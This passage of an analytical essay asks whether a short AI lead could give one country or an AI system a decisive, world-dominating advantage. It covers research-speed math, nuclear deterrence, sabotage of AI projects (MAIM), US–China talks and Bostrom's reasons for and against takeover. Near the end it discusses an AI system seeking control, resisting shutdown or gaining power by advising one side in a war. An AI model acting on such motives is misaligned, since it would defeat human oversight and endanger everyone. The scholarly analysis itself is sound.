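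JoshuaFox holds that the American nuclear monopoly was a decisive advantage that the United States chose not to use. Lumifer holds that it gave the United States only military superiority. If Lumifer is right, American restraint is poor evidence of how a country with a decisive advantage would behave. The United States was also the hegemon after the Cold War, but it still lost to the Taliban after twenty years of fighting.

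### How a short lead could become a large one

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists keeping a lead in AI and turning that lead into a decisive advantage as separate challenges for an American national AI project. The usual proposal for gaining a decisive advantage is to put a very large number of AI systems to work on military research. A developer can run as many copies of a trained model as it has chips for, so its research workforce could grow much faster than a human one.

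Suppose the leader's AI systems cooperate and supply 1,000 times as much research effort as the country had before. Progress would speed up by a factor of less than 1,000, because researchers duplicate one another's work and use up the easiest ideas. A simple way to represent this is to raise the effort to a power below 1. With an exponent of 0.5, research would be about 32 times faster, since 32 is roughly the square root of 1,000. In six months, the leader would complete research that would have taken about 16 years at the earlier pace.

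Some of the work may be impossible to speed up. Engineers have to test a new engine or explosive physically, and adding more AI systems does not make engine parts wear out sooner. If such work took up a fifth of a one-year project and everything else became 32 times faster, the project would take 0.2 + 0.8/32 = 0.225 years. Research would be only about 4.4 times as fast overall, so six months of work would achieve what used to take about 2.2 years.

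The inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for superintelligent systems. The most disputed is the share of work that cannot be sped up, which also has the largest effect on the result:

| Share of work that cannot be sped up | Overall pace | Earlier research completed in six months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 times | 16 years |
| 5 percent | 12 times | 6 years |
| 20 percent | 4.4 times | 2.2 years |
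| 50 percent | 1.9 times | 1 year |

The exponent matters much less once there is a bottleneck. If a fifth of the work cannot be sped up, raising the exponent from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the overall pace only from 4.4 to 4.8 times the original, and even unlimited research effort could not raise it above 5 times.

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner imagines the military progress of the twentieth century compressed into less than a decade, which is more than ten times the original pace. With 1,000 times the effort and an exponent of 0.5, the work that can be sped up would go about 32 times as fast, so overall progress could be that fast only if less than about 7 percent of the work cannot be sped up. His Gulf War comparison involved a lead of 20 to 30 years. A country could build that lead in 8 to 11 months at 32 times the normal pace, but would need four and a half to seven years at 4.4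 times.

Takahashi gives a reason to expect the share to be large in fields that depend on new physics. An experiment takes at least as long as the process it studies, and simulating a material's basic properties usually takes longer than the real process because the computer has to calculate at a finer level of detail. These limits hardly apply to hacking, where a system can test an attack on a copy of the target's software within seconds. A short lead is therefore more likely to become a large one in cyberwarfare than in physical weapons.

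More computing power may also bring less advantage in a direct contest than one would expect. Takahashi argues that a system usually has to do far more calculation to predict its opponents slightly better. If looking one move further ahead doubles the calculation, 1,000 times the computing power lets a system look only about ten moves further. He still thinks a lucky, temporary lead could become decisive if the holder used it to gain technology or resources before others caught up.

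In a contribution to KatjaGrace's guide, Paul Christiano objected more broadly that a small group with better technology would usually still do research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. A team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. This objection is strong against a takeover by a small company but weaker against one by the United States, which already produces about a quarter of world output and would need a far smaller increase.

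### The Spanish conquests

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that a country that alone had superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. The Spaniards had steel, horses, guns and ocean-going ships, and their opponents had none of these. JoshuaFox cited the two conquests as an example of a decisive advantage and thought that the Spaniards' success in both cases showed they had more than luck.

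Others in the discussion pointed out that the Spaniards also had help from disease and local allies. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed many people there, including the new Aztec emperor, Cuitláhuac. In the Andes, an epidemic had probably killed the previous Inca ruler before Pizarro arrived. Two of the ruler's sons then fought a civil war, which had just ended when Pizarro captured the winner.

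Cortés's local allies supplied most of the soldiers who defeated the Aztecs. Tlaxcala, a state the Aztecs had never conquered, joined him in 1519, and other cities followed. Tens of thousands of local fighters took part in the final siege of Tenochtitlan, alongside roughly 900 Spaniards.

Cortés's defeat in 1520 suggests that better weapons alone would not have been enough to conquer the Aztecs. That summer, before smallpox had spread through Tenochtitlan, the Aztecs drove him out of the city and killed hundreds of his men. He won in 1521 with similar weapons and fewer Spanish troops, but by then he had many more allies, and smallpox had weakened the defenders. Technology also contributed, because he had built armed ships to control the lake around the city.

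In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo replied that help from allies does not weaken the comparison, because an AI system could find allies too. It might advise one side in a war among humans and end up in charge when the war ended. This is a good reply to the view that a conqueror must defeat the whole world alone. But the Spaniards could recruit Tlaxcala partly because it was already at war with the Aztecs and could not know what Spanish rule would bring. Governments today know this history and may be more wary of such an alliance.

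A technological lead could also shrink during a war. The Mapuche of southern Chile had neither steel nor horses when the Spaniards invaded in the mid-sixteenth century. They captured horses, learned to fight on horseback and kept most of their territory independent until the nineteenth century.

The Aztecs and Incas could kill Spaniards in America, but they had no means of attacking Spain. Today, by contrast, a nuclear power that is losing a war can still destroy its enemy's cities.

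### Dominance below the nuclear level

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of military advantage that AI might bring. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could project power widely and subdue its opponents, but nuclear deterrence would still work. Such a state might have much better drones, or a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", a state could also overcome nuclear deterrence, and its rivals would be at its mercy.

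Only a strategic monopoly is a decisive advantage. A state with subnuclear dominance might defeat the Russian army within days, but it would have to stop before the Russian government decided that it had nothing left to lose. Even a cyberattack would be dangerous, because a country that lost power and water might retaliate with nuclear weapons.

To gain a strategic monopoly, the leading country would have to defeat its rivals' second-strike forces, which could retaliate after a first attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, discussed three ways to do this in an interview that 80,000 Hours published in March 2026. The country could destroy all the weapons before launch, disable the systems that carry the launch order, or shoot down the missiles in flight.

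### Submarines and mobile missiles

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies search mainly by sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that scan for surface wakes. A navy could also send out many underwater drones. But most drones cannot stay at sea for long, and a defender can jam the sensors or confuse them by playing recordings of submarines. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed just one submarine could lose most of its large cities.

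Winter-Levy said the American navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the Cold War, because they were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Even then, the United States could never be confident of destroying them all. He also cited a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

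Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks the danger is greater. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes a dense network of radar satellites that would detect the wakes of moving submarines. Other satellites would use pulses of light to find stationary submarines down to 200 metres, which covers their usual depths. Both methods would reveal a submarine only temporarily, and the light pulses need clear weather, so underwater drones would have to follow each submarine once the satellites found it. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of its own radar network in 2028.

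Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on trucks, which move between hiding places. AI is well suited to finding these trucks, because the United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. If AI narrowed a truck's location to a small enough area, the attacker could bombard the whole area with nuclear weapons without knowing the truck's exact position.

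But many of the defences are cheap. A government can hang netting over roads, build decoy trucks or have its real trucks drive faster. Lalwani and Winter-Levy stress that a country does not need AI as good as the leader's to do these things.

### Command systems and missile defence

An attack on command systems could delay retaliation while the attacker looked for the remaining weapons. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars and mobile command posts. Winter-Levy considered hacking the most plausible way for AI to disable such a system, and also the hardest to assess. An attacker cannot test its malware on the real network, because the defender might mistake the test for the start of a war.

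Even successful hacking might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch a retaliatory strike if its leaders were dead.

Missile defence would have to stop any missiles that survived a first strike. Interceptors may have to hit hundreds of warheads travelling at 20 times the speed of sound within about half an hour. The country launching them can add decoys for much less than the defender pays for more interceptors. According to Winter-Levy, the United States might spend $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's. Russia is also developing weapons that go around such defences, including a nuclear-armed underwater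 drone.

Pimpale argues that cost is the real obstacle to missile defence and that AI could remove it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that can stop it costs $10 million. If AI reduced the interceptor's price to $100,000, defence would become much cheaper than attack. That would be a hundredfold fall, but Pimpale predicts that AI could reduce the cost of military equipment by a factor of about ten by the mid-2030s, which would only bring the interceptor down to the missile's price of $1 million.

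Pimpale's own figures cast some doubt on a tenfold fall in costs. In the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, he found that research and administration make up between half and two thirds of spending. If AI made all of that work free and changed nothing else, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, AI would also have to cut the cost of making the products by between two thirds and four fifths. Pimpale thinks large savings are possible there too, because much of a component's price covers design and testing.

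### Why partial success may not be enough

An attacker has to succeed against all these weapons at the same time. Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has about a 90 percent chance of destroying every submarine but only a one-in-three chance of destroying all 110 targets. The outcomes would probably not be independent, since a decoy that fools the attacker once may fool it every time.

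*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to work out when a first strike would be worthwhile. If the strike succeeds with probability π, making the attempt costs I, and failure brings damage D, the value of victory must be greater than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If the attempt takes few resources, an attacker with a one-in-three chance of success should strike only if victory is worth more than twice the damage that failure would bring. With a 99 percent chance, victory has to be worth only about a hundredth of that damage. By raising the chance of success, AI could therefore make a first strike much more tempting without making success certain.

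The paper contrasts this with a race to AGI, where it assumes the winner dominates the loser completely and need not fear retaliation. That assumption is the main point in dispute. A country that loses the race still has its submarines, and it can retaliate until the winner can find them.

Experts also disagree about whether it is useful to destroy only part of an enemy's nuclear arsenal. Many academics argue that destroying 90 percent of a large arsenal is pointless, because the remaining tenth would still devastate the attacker. The American government has long held that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, so it has sought the ability to destroy as many enemy weapons as possible. If the government's view is right, a country could approach a decisive advantage gradually.

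Rivals can offset gradual progress by building more weapons. China has roughly 600 warheads and is heading for about 1,500 by 2035, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. An attacker able to stop 90 percent of 600 warheads would let 60 through. It would have to stop 96 percent of 1,500 to let through the same number.

### Whether defenders could adapt in time

Most of the sceptical argument depends on defenders having time to respond. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very rapid AI progress could change their conclusion. Winter-Levy compared how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast threatened countries adapt. If the leader gains its advantage faster than its rivals adapt, they may be vulnerable for a period.

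The leading country would be most likely to surprise its rivals if AI only helped it make better use of data it already had, because rivals might not notice any change. They would probably notice millions of sensors in the ocean or thousands of new interceptors. Such projects also take years, even if AI designs them in a week.

Defenders also have slow projects. The United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and should finish it in 2031, and the class is meant to serve until late in the century. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that a country with such long building times might be unable to stay ahead of an opponent that had used AI to greatly speed up its research. It also describes scenarios in which constant innovation preserves deterrence but risks an arms race.

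Even a leader with the right technology would have to trust it. Lalwani asked whether an American president would believe an AI system that reported the position of every Chinese nuclear weapon. Nobody can rehearse a first strike on the real targets, and the president would be risking American cities on the first attempt. Winter-Levy expected such political obstacles to outlast the technical ones, but he did not know for how long.

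An AI lead could also make nuclear war more likely without giving anyone a decisive advantage. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that AI could help locate nuclear weapons, and that autonomous weapons could attack command systems very quickly. They give this danger as a reason not to race. Their argument requires only that deterrence become less reliable, which is much easier to bring about than a strike that destroys all of a rival's nuclear weapons.

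How a threatened country reacts may depend on its confidence in its own forces. Horowitz (2026) finds that states with more confidence in their ability to retaliate seem less likely to use AI in dangerous ways. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) warns that a state without that confidence might prepare to launch its missiles on warning of an attack. Its missiles could then leave before the attacker's warheads arrived, which would make the state harder to disarm, but a false alarm could start a war. The superpowers spent decades developing ways to manage such risks, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that nothing similar exists yet for AI more advanced than humans.

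The sceptics currently have the stronger case for a lead of seven months. The leader would have to find and build counters to several kinds of weapon before its rivals could respond, and some of their responses are as simple as netting. Hacking is the most important exception, because it needs no factories and rivals may not see it coming.

### When wealth amounts to domination

Davidson's route, in which one country outgrows the rest of the world, would avoid a first strike. But a country with most of the world's output does not automatically control the others. Winter-Levy pointed out that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times the economic strength of North Korea, yet can do very little to make its government give way on matters it cares about. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but Winter-Levy thinks that disputes between nuclear powers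 depend less on wealth than on which side cares more and will accept a greater risk of war.

An enormously wealthy country might eventually be able to afford a defence against nuclear weapons. Suppose other countries spend 5 percent of their output on missiles, and the leader has to spend ten times as much to stop them. If the leader produces 60 percent of world output, it would have to spend a third of its own output on defence. If it produces 99 percent, that share falls to about half a percent.

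A country would therefore need much more of world output to dominate the others than the half it needs to start outgrowing them. This calculation also assumes that the interceptors work and that the other countries have few missiles left from before they fell behind. If they still had an arsenal like Russia's today, their share of current output would matter much less.

Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and the leader could dominate them sooner than it could dominate the nuclear powers. It could threaten to cut off their trade, or be so much stronger that they saw no point in resisting. But as long as even a few nuclear powers could refuse its demands, it would have hegemony rather than a decisive advantage.

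### Resources in space

An economic lead might also be temporary, because followers can catch up once the leader runs out of new technology to discover. Davidson suggests in an essay for Forethought that the leader could prevent this by taking resources in space while it was still ahead. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could collect all of it, and had enough raw materials, might increase its output a billionfold.

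Suppose the leader produces 90 percent of world output and uses its technological lead to claim 90 percent of the Sun's energy. When the other countries later learn everything the leader knows, its lead in technology ends, but its lead in resources is permanent because the others still have only a tenth of the energy.

This makes an existing advantage last longer but does not increase it. If a country with 60 percent of world output also took 60 percent of the energy, its share would stay the same. Davidson leaves open whether the first country into space could take a much larger share there than it has on Earth. If it could, a moderate lead might create dominance as well as preserve it.

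Whether a lead is decisive depends partly on how quickly the leader's equipment can multiply. Suppose two countries build solar collectors that make more collectors, and one starts six months before the other. If the number of collectors doubles every year, the leader will have about 59 percent of them by the time the two countries have used up the available sunlight. If it doubles every month, the leader will have more than 98 percent. Nobody knows how fast such machines could multiply, so it is unclear how much a six-month lead would matter.

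Other countries might see that they were about to fall permanently behind and refuse to allow it. Davidson suggests that the leader might reassure them with a credible promise to respect their sovereignty. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids any country to claim territory in space, but it would give little protection against a country that nobody could punish. The leader would also have to defend its solar collectors against every rival that could still launch a rocket. A country that wanted to keep most of the Sun's energy would therefore need a large military advantage before it began.

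## What rivals can do before the advantage is decisive

The leading country needs time to turn its lead into a decisive advantage, and its rivals can use that time to sabotage its AI projects, join forces or negotiate. Premise 3 fails if any of these responses works soon enough.

### The reasoning behind preventive action

A pre-emptive attack hits an enemy who is about to strike. A preventive attack comes earlier, when no strike is imminent but the attacker expects to be much weaker later. A declining power weighs the losses it would suffer by acting now against the position it expects to be in if it waits.

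Suppose a rival values its present independence at 100 and life under a dominant leader at 20. Sabotaging the leader's AI project would certainly stop it, but the rival would lose 30, including the damage from any retaliation, and be left with 70. If the rival waits, and the leader has a probability p of gaining a decisive advantage, the rival can expect 100 − 80p. It should act if p is above 37.5 percent. If sabotage has only an even chance of working, the threshold rises to 75 percent.

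The rival usually has to guess how close the leader is to success. Suppose the project is equally likely to be close, with a 90 percent chance of producing a decisive advantage, or far away, with a 10 percent chance. The overall chance is 50 percent, so a rival with reliable sabotage should act, even though half the time it will attack a project that posed little threat. If the rival thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that the project is close, the overall chance falls to 26 percent. The rival should then wait, though it will sometimes wait too long.

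Better information would help both sides. In the first case, an accurate inspection would raise the rival's expected value from 70 to 81, because the rival would attack only if the project was close. A leader with a harmless project would not be attacked.

The rival might also wait six months to find out whether the project is close. In the same case, waiting is better than acting at once unless a project that is close has more than a 44 percent chance of giving the leader a decisive advantage within those six months. Rivals therefore have more reason to attack on weak evidence when progress is fast.

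Governments have considered preventive attacks more often than they have carried them out. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, but Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Iraq and Syria had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States and China do, so an attack on their data centres would be far more dangerous.

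### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state making an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals would act because they would be in danger whether the state controlled its AI or lost control of it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already exists, because AI projects are much easier to sabotage than to protect.

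They offer it partly as an argument against a crash American programme to build superintelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Satellites could easily observe the site, and many of its top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. The Chinese government would be unlikely to wait for the result without acting.

For MAIM to work, rivals must be able to see the leader's progress, disrupt it, recognise when to act and keep the conflict limited. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger thezvi challenges all four conditions, though he thinks a country should have the ability to carry out such a plan.

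Rivals can probably see much of a leading AI project at present. Training a leading model takes enormous data centres, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that a single unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies. thezvi replies that companies have hardly tried to hide their work. They could start later, and might spread training over many smaller sites at some loss of efficiency. A better algorithm is even harder to observe, because it can run in a building that rivals have already photographed.

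The MAIM paper suggests that rivals could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. AI systems could examine the code on site and report only whether the project was keeping to agreed limits, whereas human inspectors would be more likely to learn secrets. But both governments would have to trust the inspecting system, and it could examine only the sites the rival knew about.

Rivals can have an insider tamper with training data, hack in to damage a model during training, or, more openly, shut down a data centre's cooling or power. Training often goes wrong by itself, so the developer may not realise that anyone has interfered. Burying a data centre would protect it from missiles but not from insiders or hackers, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total.

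thezvi doubts that sabotage would achieve much. Developers keep backups, so an attack might delay them by only a few months. He also expects human saboteurs to become less effective as AI systems do more of the work and check it for errors. The computer worm Stuxnet, which Hendrycks and colleagues use as a model for covert sabotage, shows the problem. It damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, but Iran replaced them and later enriched far more uranium than before.

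If a rival's sabotage delayed the leader by three months every year while the rival's own research continued normally, it would erase a seven-month lead in a little over two years. But the rival would have to repeat the sabotage after the leader had improved its defences, and the leader would probably retaliate with sabotage of its own. Two years would also be far too long in a very fast intelligence explosion.

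Knowing when to act may be the hardest condition to meet. Instruments around the world can detect a nuclear test, but no comparable event marks the arrival of superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues treat fully autonomous AI research as the most dangerous step and distinguish it from research in which AI only assists people. But a laboratory could move gradually from assisted to autonomous research as its staff approved more of the AI's decisions without checking them.

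thezvi argues that deterrence also requires common knowledge. The leader must believe that its rivals understand what superintelligence would mean and would risk a war to stop it. Rivals may be tempted to pretend that nothing is happening, and a leader who expects this may go ahead. North Korea correctly gambled that nobody would go far enough to stop it from building nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to say in advance which projects they consider dangerous and how they would respond. Such statements would reduce misunderstandings, but a leader might still doubt that a rival would risk its own cities over a forecast.

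"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes an escalation ladder to keep the conflict limited. It runs from spying through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres to wider hostilities. The paper recommends building data centres far from cities and developing more kinds of cyberattack, so that nobody needs to use missiles. thezvi thinks missile strikes on many data centres would probably lead to full-scale war. He adds that some states have deliberately placed military targets among civilians, which is the opposite of what the plan requires.

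The second and fourth conditions are also in tension. Corrupting one training run is unlikely to start a war, but the developer can restore a backup. Destroying the power stations behind every large data centre would delay the leader for much longer, but the leader might treat it as an attack on the whole country. Rivals might find that no single action is both safe and effective.

These criticisms weaken the case for MAIM as a reliable barrier, but a threat does not have to be certain to influence a leader. A government that sees a one-in-four chance of losing its largest data centres might delay a risky project or accept inspections. But it might go ahead anyway if it believed the winner would rule the world. Hendrycks and colleagues see MAIM as a temporary standoff, during which governments would have a reason to agree on better ways of checking one another.

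### Joining forces

Rivals could instead combine their chips and researchers. The Institute for Progress estimates that a pooled project that doubled Chinese laboratories' computing power would shorten the American lead by about three months.

Rivals would find it difficult to recruit partners with much to contribute to AI research. Taiwan and the Netherlands, home to TSMC and ASML, work closely with the American government. Russia has a large nuclear arsenal but makes few advanced chips, so an alliance between China and Russia would be much stronger in deterrence than in AI research. Countries could also form trading blocs to keep the leader from outgrowing them, though this would take years.

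A pooled project could include the leader as well. Hendrycks and colleagues mention proposals for an international AI laboratory like CERN, the European centre for particle physics, and compare them to the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to place atomic energy under an international authority. The United States would give up its own bombs only after inspections and controls were in place. The Soviet Union refused the plan, which would have required it to stop its own programme while the Americans still had their weapons and to trust them to disarm later.

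### Bargaining and the commitment problem

Preventive conflict is wasteful, so both sides should in principle prefer a deal. The rival in the earlier example expects 70 from acting and puts the leader's chance of a decisive advantage at 50 percent. It would be as willing to wait as to act if life under the leader were worth 40 instead of 20. A leader with most of the world's wealth could easily provide that much, for example by sharing medicines and energy and letting the rival govern itself.

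A deal would require the leader to keep its promises after the rival had lost any means of enforcing them. The rival can sabotage a data centre today, which gives the leader a reason to make concessions, but that reason disappears once the advantage is decisive. Both sides can foresee this. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can cause a war even if an enforceable deal would have left both countries better off.

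A more generous offer can make up for some distrust. If the leader promises the rival a position worth 60, the rival should wait if it thinks the promise has at least an even chance of holding. If the leader promises full independence, worth 100, a one-in-four chance is enough. But promises about the distant future are easy to make, and the more a leader has promised, the more it can gain by breaking its word. The government that made the promise may also have lost power by the time it comes due.

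Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory after Russia, the United States and Britain promised in a 1994 memorandum to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. Many other agreements between unequal states have lasted, usually because the stronger state still needed something from the weaker one or had to worry about how others would react. A state with a decisive advantage would need less from weaker states and have less reason to worry about how others would react.

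It would help if the leader immediately gave its rival part of what it is offering, such as chips or access to its best models. But this would also shrink its lead, and its own citizens might object. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest joint off-switches, which would let each side shut down the other's most dangerous projects. The leader would then remain vulnerable while its AI improved. This solves the problem only if the leader cannot secretly remove the switch or build a second data centre without one.

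The rival has a commitment problem too. It might accept early payments, use them to catch up and then resume its own race for dominance. A leader that expects this will be reluctant to pay.

### Agreements to slow down

An agreement to slow down would avoid some of these difficulties, because it would keep the leader from becoming dominant and neither side would have to trust a future ruler. But Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary pause would fail, because armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger it. Each side would also fear that the other was continuing in secret.

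Verification could reduce that fear. A chip can time signals from several known points to estimate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is accurate enough to show which country it is in. Tamper-evident cameras can watch declared data centres, and satellites can look for undeclared ones. Chip developers could also design chips to stop working without regular authorisation, or limit how many can connect to one another. Hendrycks and colleagues propose these measures mainly to keep chips from smugglers and terrorists, but treaty inspectors could use them too.

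Inspectors could count chips much more easily than they could measure improvements in software. This matters more the faster AI progresses. Suppose two countries stop at the same level, one cheats, and inspectors need three months to discover it. If AI capability doubles every seven months, the cheater becomes about 35 percent more capable than the other country. If it doubles every month, the cheater becomes eight times as capable, and an inspection system that could be adequate at the slower rate could be nearly useless.

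### American and Chinese talks in 2026

The U.S. and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but they have not agreed to limit its development. They held their first AI talks of the 2026 summit diplomacy shortly before President Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). At the summit, they agreed to continue the talks under the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to meet again by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

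The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the announcement, notes that the White House gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would disclose. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both countries would first need rules requiring their own AI companies to report incidents. He suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country could be one trigger for a warning.

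In a speech on 10 November, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he described their dialogue partly as a way to prevent misunderstandings. Six days later the American government tightened its chip controls.

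Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all major military operations that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that American laboratories still needed to keep their lead. The Chinese foreign ministry's account called for human control of AI but mentioned no specific military limits, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither side has published rules or a way to check compliance. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

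On 20 November Trump said that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain or when negotiations would begin. In Shenzhen that week, Trump had rejected any global regulation that would restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. The two statements are compatible if he wants a narrow agreement with China alone.

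Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Their trade truce ends on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures against the new chip controls. A wider dispute could therefore harm the AI talks.

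So far the talks have dealt mainly with accidents and loss of human control. They could make a preventive conflict less likely, because a government that can quickly ask about a cyberattack is less likely to mistake a runaway AI agent for deliberate sabotage. But nothing announced by early December would let either country inspect the other's laboratories or slow its progress. Chris McGuire, a former American security official whom VOA cites, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow. He thinks China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up.

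### Fast and hidden advances

Rivals have the best chance of blocking premise 3 if the leader's advantage depends on years of visible construction. They could then sabotage some of the work, expand their own forces and demand inspections. As long as they keep nuclear forces that can survive a first strike, the leader also has to be careful about how it retaliates.

Rivals are in a much worse position if the decisive advance is a software improvement inside an existing data centre. A laboratory might automate its research and have far better systems two months later, while foreign governments were still arguing over whether its latest public model was dangerous. Sabotage would come too late unless rivals already had access to the laboratory's computers. An alliance would take longer to organise, and rivals could rely least on a promise from the leader at the time they most needed one.

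However, rivals who believe that a hidden project could reach superintelligence within weeks may attack it without proof, even if it is nowhere close. Secrecy can therefore help a leader gain a decisive advantage, but it can also provoke a war that prevents the leader from gaining one.

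## Whether the holder would become a singleton

If rivals fail to stop the leader in time, it will have the means to dominate the world. Premise 4 is that the leader would then use them. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave several reasons why a human government might hold back, but he argued that most of them would apply less strongly to an AI system acting on its own behalf.

### Reasons to use the advantage

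The leader's most pressing reason to act is that its advantage may not last. If it is a few months ahead, it will lose its position unless it stops the followers. A follower that later builds superintelligence could threaten the leader, or lose control of the system and endanger everyone.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine". Its supporters expect the first country with superintelligence to be able to shut down every other AI programme by threats or force, which would make its position permanent. A government with no wish to rule anyone might still shut down the others out of fear.

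### Reasons to hold back

People and governments usually value extra resources less as they acquire more. Bostrom's example is that a state will not normally risk all its territory for a 10 percent chance of making it ten times larger. On average the gamble would leave the state with as much territory as before, but most governments do not value ten times the land ten times as much. If the value of land rises with the square root of its area, ten times the land is worth only about 3.2 times as much, and the state should refuse unless its chance of success is above about 32 percent. An AI system that values every extra unit of resources equally would accept any chance above 10 percent.

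In the comments on KatjaGrace's guide, a reader called Larks wrote that the United States in 1945 would probably have refused a gamble with even odds of world dominance or destruction. An AI system that was indifferent to risk and wanted the resources of space might have accepted it.

Caution of this kind matters less as the advantage grows. A state with a 99 percent chance of success takes little risk, so if it holds back, it probably does not want to rule the world or thinks that doing so would be wrong.

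An AI system might not want to rule the world either. Wu (2022), in the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, accepts that human restraints would have less effect on AI, but argues that a system with several goals might find it can balance them best without controlling the world. This is possible, though Wu also expects that training may strengthen a system's tendency to avoid being switched off. Even a system with modest goals could want control for that reason.

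Moral rules can keep a government from trying to rule the world, whatever its chance of success. Bostrom mentions rules that forbid an action regardless of its benefits, and the human habit of acting according to a role instead of pursuing a goal. A president who thinks the job is to defend the country may never seriously consider conquering others. Bostrom claims only that an AI system need not have such limits, though developers can try to train them into it.

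Uncertainty about the results is another restraint on a takeover. Revolutions often disappoint the people who start them, which makes people wary of drastic steps they cannot reverse. A superintelligent system might foresee the results much better, but so might a government that asked such a system for advice.

Better technology would make a takeover easier for any holder. Bostrom imagines a country so advanced that its propaganda persuades people elsewhere to lay down their weapons. He doubts there would be a convincing moral objection if the aim were a fair world government. Dialogue Review suggests that the public might accept an all-powerful AI because it already tolerates digital monopolies. That comparison is weak, since people can stop using a search engine.

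Conspirators also have to fear one another. Bostrom argues that a majority that seized power could keep splitting, as the trading blocs do in Davidson's example, so each member has a reason to keep to the existing rules. But a single AI agent would have no factions, and a dictator whose AI systems did all the work would have few people to fear.

A government with obedient superintelligent systems would therefore be much less restrained by uncertainty, cost and fear of insiders. The main restraints left would be limited ambition and moral rules, which depend heavily on who is in charge. This weakens Bostrom's contrast between human and artificial holders of a lead, because the human holder would have superintelligence too.

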